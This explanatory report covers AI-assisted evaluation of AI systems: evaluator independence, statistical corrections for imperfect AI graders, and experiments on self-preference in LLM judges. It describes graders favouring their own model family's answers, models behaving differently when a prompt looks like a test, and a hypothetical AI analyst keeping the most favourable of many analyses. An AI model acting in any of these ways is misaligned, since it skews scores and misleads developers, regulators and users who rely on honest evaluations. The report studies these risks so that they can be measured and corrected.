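# Using AI to design, randomise and analyse evaluations of AI systems, and the independence of evaluators

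## The steps of an evaluation and the two kinds of independence

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test of what the system can do, what it tends to do, or what happens when people use it. Developers run evaluations on their own models, outside organisations run them to check developers' claims, and governments and businesses use the results to decide which systems to adopt. A common form is the benchmark, which combines a scoring rule with a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to many models.

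Language models now do much of this work, including writing test questions, running the tests, marking the answers and analysing the scores. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that its models could produce multiple-choice tests in minutes, where people needed days or months. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare models. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint body on AI testing whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

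The AI that helps with an evaluation is often related to the model being tested. Readers then have to ask whether it makes the same mistakes as that model, and whether the developer, who controls both, could influence the result.

### One invented test, from claim to report

Suppose a company claims that its model A answers medical questions better than a rival's model B. The company's staff test this claim with help from a sibling of model A, a smaller model that the company trained on much the same data. The systems under evaluation, A and B, are called the target models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, groups such work into three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The steps below divide the work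 more finely.

The first step is to make the claim precise enough to test. "Better" could mean more accurate, safer or easier to follow, and the company can ask the sibling for a more precise version. If the staff settle on the wording after seeing some scores, they may pick the sense in which A wins. Preregistration guards against this by having the evaluators write down and approve the plan before they use the target models.

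The company then chooses the property to measure, say "gives adults correct advice about everyday symptoms". The sibling can draft a definition and search for existing benchmarks that fit. But although a machine can easily mark answers to exam questions, it can hardly judge whether a follow-up question to a patient is well chosen. The International Network warns that deciding to automate grading makes evaluators more likely to measure whatever a machine can score.

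The sibling saves the most time in writing the questions. It can produce 1,000 of them, with an answer key, in a morning. Anthropic found that people still had to verify such tests, and warned that a model's biases and fabrications may pass into them in ways that are hard to untangle. Suppose the sibling has learned a wrong maximum dose for a common painkiller. The wrong dose goes into the key, model A gives the same wrong dose because it learned from the same data, and model B loses a mark for giving the right one. When two models make mistakes on the same items more often than expected by chance, those mistakes are called shared errors. Human question writers make mistakes too (Anthropic found mislabelled and unanswerable questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark), but their mistakes are less likely to coincide with A's.

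The next step is to choose which questions count towards the final score. The International Network advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one part of the items, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and to report results only on a separate part that nobody looked at during tuning. That leaves the company about 300 questions for the final score. The sibling can sort the questions by topic and draw the 300, but a draw that favoured A's strong topics would inflate A's score even if the answer key had no errors. Even with a fair draw, there are two quantities to estimate. NIST's 2026 statistical report, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and each needs its own margin of error.

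Assigning conditions is simple here, because both models answer all 300 questions. The remaining steps are to hide the models' names and shuffle the order in which the grader sees the two answers. If A's answer comes first more often, nobody can separate the effect of position from the quality of the answer. A language model can write out the order, but an ordinary random-number generator is less error-prone.

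During the run the sibling can write the code, send the questions, adjust the prompts and watch for failures. Anthropic reported that small formatting changes, such as changing the answer labels from (A) to (1) or adding a space, could shift accuracy on MMLU by about 5 per cent. Using identical prompts does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Stanford researchers ran their HELM test suite on Claude with the prompt format they used for every other model, and Anthropic objected that the format did not suit Claude and gave misleading results. The International Network holds that the scoring must be the same for every model, but that prompts may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. The sibling might then tune A's prompts well and B's carelessly, without anyone intending it. B's provider might also serve a degraded copy of the model. Either model might find the answers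 online, or behave differently because the prompt looks like a test (evaluation awareness).

In the grading step, the sibling acts as an AI grader, comparing each answer with the key. The risk is self-preference, a grader's tendency to score its own or its family's outputs higher than their quality warrants. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that graders ranked their own family's medical answers, including their own, 1.27 places higher than other graders did. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no visible effect when graders used a rubric, but it tested only one model per family. The usual safeguard is to compare the grader's marks with reference labels from human experts on a representative sample.

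Suppose A gets 82 per cent of the 300 questions right and B gets 79 per cent. The sibling can do the analysis in seconds. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 3-point gap runs from about −2 to +8 points, so the data are compatible with B being slightly better. An AI analyst could also try ten ways of excluding odd answers and keep the one that gives the most favourable result. Even a correctly calculated score may be meaningless. Anthropic once ran a test of social bias on which some of its models scored 0, meaning no bias. Staff took this for progress until one of the test's designers asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, which they were not.

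Finally, the sibling drafts the report. The likely faults are omissions of the failed runs, the exact model versions and the fact that a sibling of A did the marking. The sibling can also overstate the result in the headline, writing "better for patients" instead of "a higher score on 300 written questions". The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs, including those of the AI grader's work, so that others can check the evaluation.

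### Benchmark and randomised trial

The company's test doesn't show whether people who consult model A end up better informed. To find that out, the company would need a randomised trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance. It might recruit 900 adults and assign each to model A, model B or their usual sources. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes 33 guidelines for such trials. It distinguishes them from benchmarks, which compare a model's outputs with a fixed test set, because they measure the causal effect of access to AI on what people do.

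A model can perform much better on its own than people do when using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever sources they would use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group. The transcripts suggest this was because people left out symptoms and often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. The models date from 2024 and the illnesses were imaginary, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, and the paper leaves open whether better models would close the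 gap.

Bean and colleagues also looked for a cheaper test that would have predicted these results. Scores on matching licensing-exam questions were largely uncorrelated with them. The researchers also replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, one of the three models being tested. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7 per cent of cases, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of the real participants. GPT-4o also extracted the lists of conditions from the transcripts. But for the main outcomes, the researchers scored participants against answers that physicians had agreed on or compiled, so quirks in GPT-4o's judgement could not bias those results.

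### Four kinds of validity

The same workshop paper uses a framework that the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell published in 2002 to classify the ways a study can fail. All four of the framework's categories apply to the invented case.

- Construct validity is whether a test measures the property its authors claim: the company's questions may measure recall of textbook facts rather than the ability to advise a worried parent.
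- Internal validity is whether the condition under study, and nothing else, produced the difference: if B's provider updates the model halfway through a trial, or the control group quietly consults model A, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of either model.
- External validity is whether the result holds for other people, tasks and settings: a finding from students who type tidy questions may not hold for frightened patients on a phone.
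- Statistical-conclusion validity is whether the numbers are strong enough for the conclusion: a 3-point gap with an interval from −2 to +8 does not support the word "better".

AI help can damage each kind of validity in a different way. Questions written by the sibling threaten construct validity because they cover material the sibling has learned. Using a sibling as grader threatens internal validity because the gap in scores may come from the grader rather than the answers. Simulated patients weaken external validity, and an AI analyst that tries many analyses and keeps one weakens the statistics. Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another, so a flawlessly randomised evaluation with a badly chosen outcome still answers the wrong question.

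### Institutional and technical independence

Institutional and technical independence can each exist without the other. An evaluator is institutionally independent if it takes no money from the developer, is not under the developer's control, has no staff ties to it, and can publish without its veto. An evaluation is technically independent if it uses no tools that share the target model's errors or that the model's developer can change or withdraw.

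Suppose a patients' charity repeats the company's test. The charity takes no money from the company, employs none of its former staff and will publish whatever it finds. Because it is short of funds, it reuses the company's questions and has the sibling model mark the answers through the company's ordinary paid service. The charity is institutionally independent, but its evaluation is technically dependent on the company. The sibling model again misses the wrong painkiller dose, and if the company replaces that model next month, nobody can repeat the grading.

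Suppose instead that the company runs the test itself but sends the answers, with the models' names removed, to a panel of physicians who mark them from their own knowledge. The marking no longer depends on a model related to A, but the company still chooses the questions, pays the physicians, and decides whether to disclose the result if B wins.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes a strict version of the institutional argument, that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, for the same structural reasons that they cannot audit their own accounts. Its authors have a stake in this argument because they are promoting a method that combines independent experts with automated judges. The use of automated judges also raises the technical question again. The comparison with auditing seems right about which results a company publishes. It is weaker on the marking, because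 marking by outsiders who do not know the models' names can be fairly trustworthy.

Complete separation between evaluators and developers is hard to get. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen when the leading companies opt in, or commission and pay for them. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) produced one firm rule, that an organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them.

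An evaluator's distance from the developer can also make it harder to bring out a model's concerning behaviour. After the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic said that it could have helped the testers bring out more concerning behaviour if its staff had known more about the testing method. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because much of the expertise in getting the most out of a model sits with its developer.

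### Audit cards

Readers can weigh all this only if the evaluator writes it down. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for doing so, built from 25 earlier papers and refined through interviews with experts. The form has six features, and throughout it the evaluator also justifies their choices and states the assumptions behind them and the limitations of the result. The right-hand column below shows the form filled in for the charity's test.

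| Feature | What the evaluator reports | The charity's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Expertise and background of the evaluators | Two physicians and a statistician |
| What | Model version, scope, purpose, and what would make the result obsolete | The spring versions of A and B; everyday symptoms; void after any update |
| How | Procedure and how to read the scores | 300 written questions, each answer right or wrong |
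| Access and resources | Level of access, time, computing power, funds | Ordinary customer access; six weeks |
| Integrity | Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest, pay, contracts | Own funds; no agreement with the company |
| Review and communication | Independent review, route for corrections, summary | An outside statistician read the draft |

Staufer and colleagues then scored how much 20 published reports on leading models, dating from 2023 to early 2025, disclosed, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). They did not score the quality of the work. Scope averaged 1.25, procedure 1.15, access and resources 0.35, and integrity 0.15. Only three of the 20 reports gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about the people who supplied human comparison scores, not the evaluators. The scoring is coarse and the reports are no longer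 recent, but the facts most relevant to institutional independence were missing most often.

The card has a gap on the technical side, because the checklist contains no question about which AI model wrote the items, graded the answers or analysed the data. Its nearest item concerns "specialized tools or software", though a careful evaluator might mention the model under "how". The charity's entries therefore look reassuring without disclosing that a sibling of model A marked the answers. A short disclosure would fill the gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a brief note that Claude suggested candidate principles and guidelines, which the authors then selected and revised. For the charity, a sentence or two could state which model marked the answers, which company made it, and how often physicians agreed with its marks on a sample.

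## Statistical theory: how a grader's errors change the result

In the invented medical test, a sibling of model A marked the answers of both target models, and the company would ordinarily report the share that passed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most existing pipelines either treat an AI grader's marks as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as combining marks from several prompts. Much of the theory for AI graders comes from epidemiologists, who faced the same problem decades ago with screening tests that missed some sick people and flagged some healthy ones.

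### What an imperfect grader does to a score

Let p be the true success rate, the share of the target model's answers that are right. Let s be the share of right answers that the grader passes (its sensitivity) and c the share of wrong answers that it fails (its specificity). Right answers make up a share p of the total, and the grader passes s of them. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − p, and the grader mistakenly passes 1 − c of those. Adding the two gives

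observed rate = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Suppose model B gets 60 per cent of the questions right, and the sibling passes 90 per cent of B's right answers and fails 80 per cent of its wrong ones. The observed rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62. The sibling mismarks 14 per cent of the answers, but the observed rate is only two percentage points too high because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out.

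Now suppose that model A is as good as B, but the sibling shares some of A's errors and so fails only 70 per cent of A's wrong answers. A's observed rate is then 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, four points above B's, even though the models are equally good. Marking more questions doesn't remove the gap, because sampling noise didn't cause it. Experiments on self-preference and shared errors have tried to measure how large such differences are in practice. Errors of this kind can also reverse the conclusion of any study that uses AI-generated labels as data.

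The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger models, with s at 0.90 throughout.

| True success rate | Observed if c = 0.80 | Observed if c = 0.70 | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 48% | 7 points |
| 60% | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| 90% | 83% | 84% | 1 point |

The observed scores are closer together than the true scores. In the second column, a true rise of 60 points appears as a rise of 42, because each point of real improvement adds only s + c − 1 points to the observed rate, here 0.7. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

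The error also changes direction as a model's true rate rises. The grader overstates the rate below a crossover point and understates it beyond that point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the crossover point as (1 − c)/(2 − s − c), which is about 67 per cent for the stricter grader above and 75 per cent for the more lenient one. Leniency towards wrong answers matters less as models improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to pass. For strong models, unequal treatment of right answers distorts the comparison more. If the sibling passed 95 per cent of A's right answers and 90 per cent of B's, and both models had a true rate of 90 per cent, their measured rates would differ by 4.5 points.

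An AI grader's rate of agreement with human markers, which evaluators often cite in its defence, guarantees little about the accuracy of its scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader agrees with humans on a share r of a model's answers, the model's score can still be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. Without further assumptions, the grader can only be relied on to rank two models correctly if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Ranking models two percentage points apart therefore requires more than 99 per cent agreement on each model's answers.

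A grader's errors can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose the grader's own answers serve as the answer key, and every model correctly answers all the questions the grader does, plus some others. Each additional correct answer conflicts with the key and counts as a mistake, so the best model ranks last. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4 as the grader and partly fictitious models, made by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers. When Llama 3 70B graded ten real models, the ranking was badly out of order but not reversed.

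### Correcting the score, and when the correction backfires

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (observed rate + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

For B this gives (0.62 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 0.60. For A, which has its own value of c, it gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction for screening tests in 1978. To use it, the company needs physicians to mark a sample of answers so that it can estimate s and c.

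That sample brings in uncertainty of its own, which the raw score hides. If the grader marks n answers with an observed rate o, and s and c come from m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers, then the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Suppose the sibling marks 1,000 of B's answers, and physicians have separately checked its marking on 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The sibling's marks alone would give 62 per cent, plus or minus 3 points. Correcting for its errors gives 60 per cent, plus or minus 8 points. Even unlimited AI marking would only reduce that margin to about 6.7 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the physicians' sample. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers, then directing the remaining human effort to whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

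Checking the grader on one model's answers and using the same s and c for every other model saves money, but it can widen a false gap between models. Suppose the company uses B's values for both models. A's corrected score becomes (0.66 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or about 0.66, while B's is 0.60. The correction has widened a false gap of 4 points to nearly 6 because it divides the gap by J. A worse grader would widen it further, and with a J of 0.3 the 4 points would become about 13.

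Lee and colleagues show that s and c carry over from an easy set of questions to a hard one, provided that the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. A grader that overlooks mistakes by models from its own family breaks that condition. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the condition fails by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy on the biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw marks from one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the marks with shared values of s and c put Gemma 33 points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from −49 to −19. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong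 ones. Using separate values for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

The experiment's second grader, Gemma 4 31B, is a later model from the same family as Gemma 3, but its raw marks also put Gemma 3 well behind. So a grader's errors can depend heavily on the target model without favouring models from the grader's own family.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, and the difference between the two values, as a warning sign. On the mathematics questions the difference was statistically compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between models that were 0.3 points apart. The check can therefore rule out a shared correction but can't show that one is safe. This is a case study of one pair of models, so it provides little evidence of how often such reversals happen.

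### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips s and c and estimates the grader's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. In an evaluation, the AI grader marks a large number N of answers. Humans mark a further n, and the grader marks those too. The estimate is

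(mean AI mark on the N answers) + (mean of human mark minus AI mark on the n answers)

The first term is cheap and precise but biased. The second estimates the bias and removes it. Because the two terms come from separate answers, their variances add up:

variance = Var(AI mark)/N + Var(human mark − AI mark)/n

With many AI marks, the first part is tiny. The saving comes from the second part, which is small if the grader and the humans rarely disagree.

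For model B again, the sibling marks 10,000 answers and passes 62 per cent. Physicians mark another 200 and find 120 right. The sibling passes 124 of those 200 (108 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones), so the mean difference, physician minus sibling, is −4/200, or −0.02, and the corrected estimate is 0.60. The 95 per cent interval is plus or minus 5.3 points. The physicians' 200 marks alone would have given plus or minus 6.8. Matching the combined result would take about 330 physician marks, so the 10,000 AI marks added as much precision as roughly 130 more physician marks.

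A poor grader can make this estimate noisier than one based on the human marks alone. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of the method, therefore multiplies the AI marks in both terms by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human marks. In the example the best weight is about 0.7, which narrows the interval to 4.9 points. The paper finds the tuned version "essentially never worse" than either the untuned method or the human marks alone.

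Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied these methods to model evaluation. In one experiment they estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while treating most of the labels as missing. Instead of an outside grader, they used each classifier's own confidence in its answers. This made the estimates about as precise as 50 per cent more human labels would have. Each classifier was in effect marking its own answers, so the evaluation was as technically dependent as it could be, but the estimates were still unbiased because the human labels corrected them. For this purpose, the independence of the reference labels matters much more than the independence of the grader.

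The guarantee holds only if the human-marked answers are a random sample from the same population as the rest, so physicians can't choose the interesting ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must not depend on the data used for the inference. If the company adjusts the sibling's prompt until it matches the physicians on 200 answers, and then uses those 200 to estimate the sibling's error, the estimate will be too small.

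Prediction-powered inference also fails if the human-marked questions are easier or harder than the rest. Suppose the physicians mark answers to easy questions, of which B gets 80 per cent right. With s at 0.90 and c at 0.80, the sibling passes 76 per cent, so the correction is +4 points. On a hard set where B's true rate is 50 per cent, the sibling passes 55 per cent, and the same correction raises this to 59, further from the truth. The older Rogan–Gladen formula would give exactly 50, but it needs a grader whose error rates stay the same.

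The company can get a matching sample more easily for its comparison of A and B, because it can draw answers at random from each model's test and send both sets to the physicians. In Fiedler's study, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, performed best overall. But with Mistral Large as grader, it estimated the biology gap at 14.9 points, and the interval excluded the true gap of 4.8 points.

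### How many human labels a grader can save

With unlimited AI marks and the best possible weight on them, prediction-powered inference makes each human mark count as 1/(1 − ρ²) marks, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI marks. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better when each answer is marked either right or wrong and the human-marked answers are a random sample. For B, ρ² is about 0.5, so each physician's mark counts as about two.

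The gain shrinks when the target model is strong. Suppose the same sibling, with the same s and c, marks a model that gets 90 per cent of the questions right. The sibling's agreement with the physicians rises from 86 to 89 per cent, but each physician's mark now counts as only 1.45. A grader that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the physicians 90 per cent of the time and contribute no information, so high agreement here is weak evidence that a grader is useful.

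The paper's main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half if the grader agrees with the reference labels at least 50 per cent of the time but no more often than the target model succeeds. AI marks can then at best halve the number of reference labels needed for a given precision. This condition covers the common situation in which evaluators use an older or smaller model to judge a new one that is better at the task.

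In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the gain from right-or-wrong marks was below two, and often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader express degrees of confidence raised the gain somewhat, but not above two for the strongest models. All of these models are now old. The theorem still holds, but evaluators have to check whether a current grader meets its condition on a given task.

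AI graders could save much more when they make fewer mistakes than the target model. If the grader makes only half as many, the ceiling for prediction-powered inference rises from two to four. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. That may be true when the sibling marks against a key written by physicians, since it only has to compare two texts, but it probably isn't when the sibling must judge without a key whether medical advice is sound. Dorner and colleagues also point out that the limit applies to any biased marker, including poorly instructed crowdworkers.

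### Panels of graders and groups of questions

Evaluators often try to improve on a single AI grader by averaging the marks of several. This works well if their errors are independent. Suppose that k graders have errors of equal variance σ², and that any two of them have errors with correlation r. The variance of their average error is

σ²[1 + (k − 1)r]/k

so the panel is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent graders. Five graders with r = 0 are worth five. With r = 0.6 they are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5, and no number of extra graders with the same correlation gets beyond 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The formula describes averages, and a majority vote follows it only roughly.

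It also covers only the part of the error that varies from answer to answer. If all five graders are too lenient towards model A, their average is too. Adding a grader from a different company may therefore help more than adding several from the same one. Caban (2026) recommends using graders from at least two providers in *Measurement Without Validity*. He also cites a study by Gurram in which a panel of three language models agreed with human markers less than GPT-4o-mini did on its own. The panel's kappa was 0.43 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two humans agreed with each other at 0.84.

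The same arithmetic applies to the questions. Suppose the company's 300 questions come from 60 patient stories with five questions each. A model that misreads a story is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong, so the 300 results carry less information than 300 unrelated ones. If the differences between A and B on questions from the same story correlate at 0.3, each set of five gives as much information as about 2.3 unrelated questions, and the whole test as much as about 136. The interval for A's 3-point lead, which ran from −2 to +8, then widens to roughly −4.5 to +10.5.

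Clustered standard errors make this adjustment without a separate estimate of the correlation. The analyst adds up the questions' deviations from the overall mean within each story, squares each story's total, sums the squares and divides by the square of the number of questions. The square root of the result is the standard error. If mistakes within a story tend to go the same way, the totals are large and the standard error grows. Repeated runs of the same question also need clustering, as does the physicians' sample, because a grader that misunderstands one story may mismark every answer about it.

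Widening the interval does not correct a grader's bias. Lee and colleagues note that existing frameworks for putting error bars on benchmark scores, such as the one Evan Miller published in 2024, assume that the marks are true labels. An evaluation with AI grading needs both a wider interval and a correction for the grader's bias.

### Errors that build up over several stages

AI agents use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a customer's flight. In an agent evaluation, one language model may write the tasks, another may play the customer, and a third may mark the transcript. Caban argues that the losses at these stages compound. If task writing preserves 70 per cent of what the evaluation should measure, customer simulation 80 per cent and marking 75 per cent, the result preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 per cent.

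Caban presents this as a conceptual bound and says he hasn't proved it. One weakness is that the three factors measure different things (the overlap between two sets of tasks, the match between simulated and real outcomes, and agreement between markers), so it is hard to say what their product is a percentage of. Errors at different stages might also partly cancel, for example if a confusing simulated customer makes the tasks too hard and a lenient grader then passes too much. Caban could not calculate the product for any of the five published benchmark set-ups he examined, because none had a usable measurement of the marking stage.

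The multiplication is exact in one simple case. Suppose one model reads an agent's long transcript and writes a summary saying whether the agent finished the task, and a grader then sees only the summary. If each has a J of 0.7, and the grader's mistakes depend only on what the summary says, the combined J is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A true gap of 10 points between two agents then appears as 4.9 points. Dividing the measured gap by 0.49 corrects this but also roughly doubles the noise.

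This supports Caban's point that a chain of fairly good steps can give a poor measurement. He adds that the bound is too optimistic when models from one provider do all the work, because estimates from other set-ups don't account for the habits those models share. The wrong painkiller dose in the company's answer key is one shared error, and another model of the same family might not catch it when checking the questions or the marking.

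### The values that theory leaves open

These formulas don't give the values of s, c or r. Evaluators have to measure them for the particular grader, kind of question and target model, and again when a provider updates any of the models. Many evaluators don't do this. Of the 55 papers related to agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between markers. He chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the share across the field may be lower.

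The formulas also treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human markers either agree or have a set procedure for resolving disputes. That is reasonable for a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, but much less so for whether a chatbot replied safely to someone in distress. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated such replies, and their agreement scores ranged from about 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. With labels like these, a grader's s and c depend on which psychiatrist's ratings the evaluators take as correct.

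## Controlled experiments on AI graders

To correct an AI grader's scores, evaluators need to know how often it makes mistakes and which target models benefit from them. Researchers find out by giving graders answers whose quality they can check another way, such as by asking human experts, using an answer key or running the code.

### Agreement with human markers

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues set the pattern for such experiments with MT-Bench, where a grader picks the better of two chatbots' replies to the same request. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) recounts that strong graders came close to human preferences on general chat, but that the order and length of the replies also swayed them. On JudgeBench, a later test built from difficult pairs with a known right answer, many strong graders did only slightly better than chance.

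Han and colleagues tested 54 models on an easier task. The models and three trained experts each compared 1,994 answers with a reference answer and gave them no credit, partial credit or full credit. Half of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or slightly better. Newer models had no clear advantage, and the highest agreement came from Mixtral 8x22B, an open model released in 2024. Mixtral had also written some of the answers. The researchers work for NVIDIA, whose own Nemotron models were among both the writers and the graders. Overall agreement doesn't measure whether a model graded its own answers more leniently.

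In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that compared AI graders with experts. The two agreed on 66 to 96 per cent of judgements, with a median of 83. Overall agreement can hide weak agreement on individual criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models marked chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but the kappa was 0.97 on the criterion "No Referral" and only 0.34 on "Embellishes".

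### Chance agreement and human disagreement

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the markers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave passes and fails at their usual rate without reading the answers. In the invented medical test, the sibling agreed with the physicians on 86 per cent of model B's answers and on 89 per cent of those from a stronger model, which gets 90 per cent right. Kappa, however, fell from 0.71 for model B to 0.53 for the stronger model. Almost all of the stronger model's answers pass, so chance alone would produce 76 per cent agreement, compared with 52 per cent for model B.

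Correlation can mislead because it ignores a grader's overall harshness. Han and colleagues give the example of a grader that always scores about 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with the human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. In their experiment, 36 of the 54 models passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, and nine of those then failed the test based on kappa.

Chance-corrected agreement figures can also make good markers look poor. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained people rate each of several thousand answers. All three gave the same score 81 per cent of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was only 0.28. Because most answers earned high marks, the statistic counted most of the agreement as chance. A reader needs both figures and the share of answers that received each mark.

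Agreement between humans is also the natural standard for judging an AI grader. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which tested an AI grader on machine-written literature surveys, reports an average kappa of 0.65 between the grader and human experts and 0.70 between the experts themselves. This suggests that another human expert would have agreed with the experts only slightly better than the grader did.

A grader that agrees with human experts as often as they agree with each other isn't necessarily as good as a human. If two experts disagree on a third of the answers, the grader could favour answers from its own model family on that third and still agree with each expert that often. Disagreements between people partly cancel out over hundreds of questions if they are unsystematic, but a consistent bias adds up. Agreement studies are therefore weak evidence about self-preference, which needs separate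 experiments.

### Separating favouritism from real quality

The best-known early study is Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). The researchers used prompting and further training to change how well models could recognise their own writing, and found that this ability was linearly correlated with how strongly the models favoured that writing. This suggested that graders favour their own writing because they recognise it.

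A grader that puts its own answers first may simply be right, however. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities with a regression. They collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, 5,364 answers in all, and had both people and the same nine models score them on six qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. In simplified form, their equation is

grader's score = grader's usual level + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if the answer is from its family)

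Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, the usual level is 0, and two answers both have a human score of 0.5. The grader gives another company's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. The difference of 0.25 is γ, and it doesn't depend on how good the grader's answers are on average, because the human score accounts for their quality.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores justified, and GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The effects were small, but the models' average scores were also close together, mostly between 0.90 and 1.00. The self-preference was about as large as a 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

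The method depends heavily on the human scores. If they are noisy, the regression underestimates how much of a high mark the answer deserved, and some of the remainder can end up in γ, which would make a strong model look biased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found much the same pattern when they replaced the human scores with scores from AI graders of a third family, which makes noise in the human scores a less likely explanation.

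Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used a design that doesn't need a true score for every answer. Graders from four families of open models compared pairs of answers from those families to 194 prompts. They saw each pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts, and no grader saw an answer it had written. An obvious measure of bias is how much more a grader supports its own family than it supports the others, but this largely tracked the quality of each family's answers. Qwen, whose answers were the best, looked very biased by that measure (16 points), and Yi, whose answers were the worst, didn't look biased at all.

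The researchers therefore held the answers fixed and changed the grader. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answers | Grader from the same family | Average of the other three graders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
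| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

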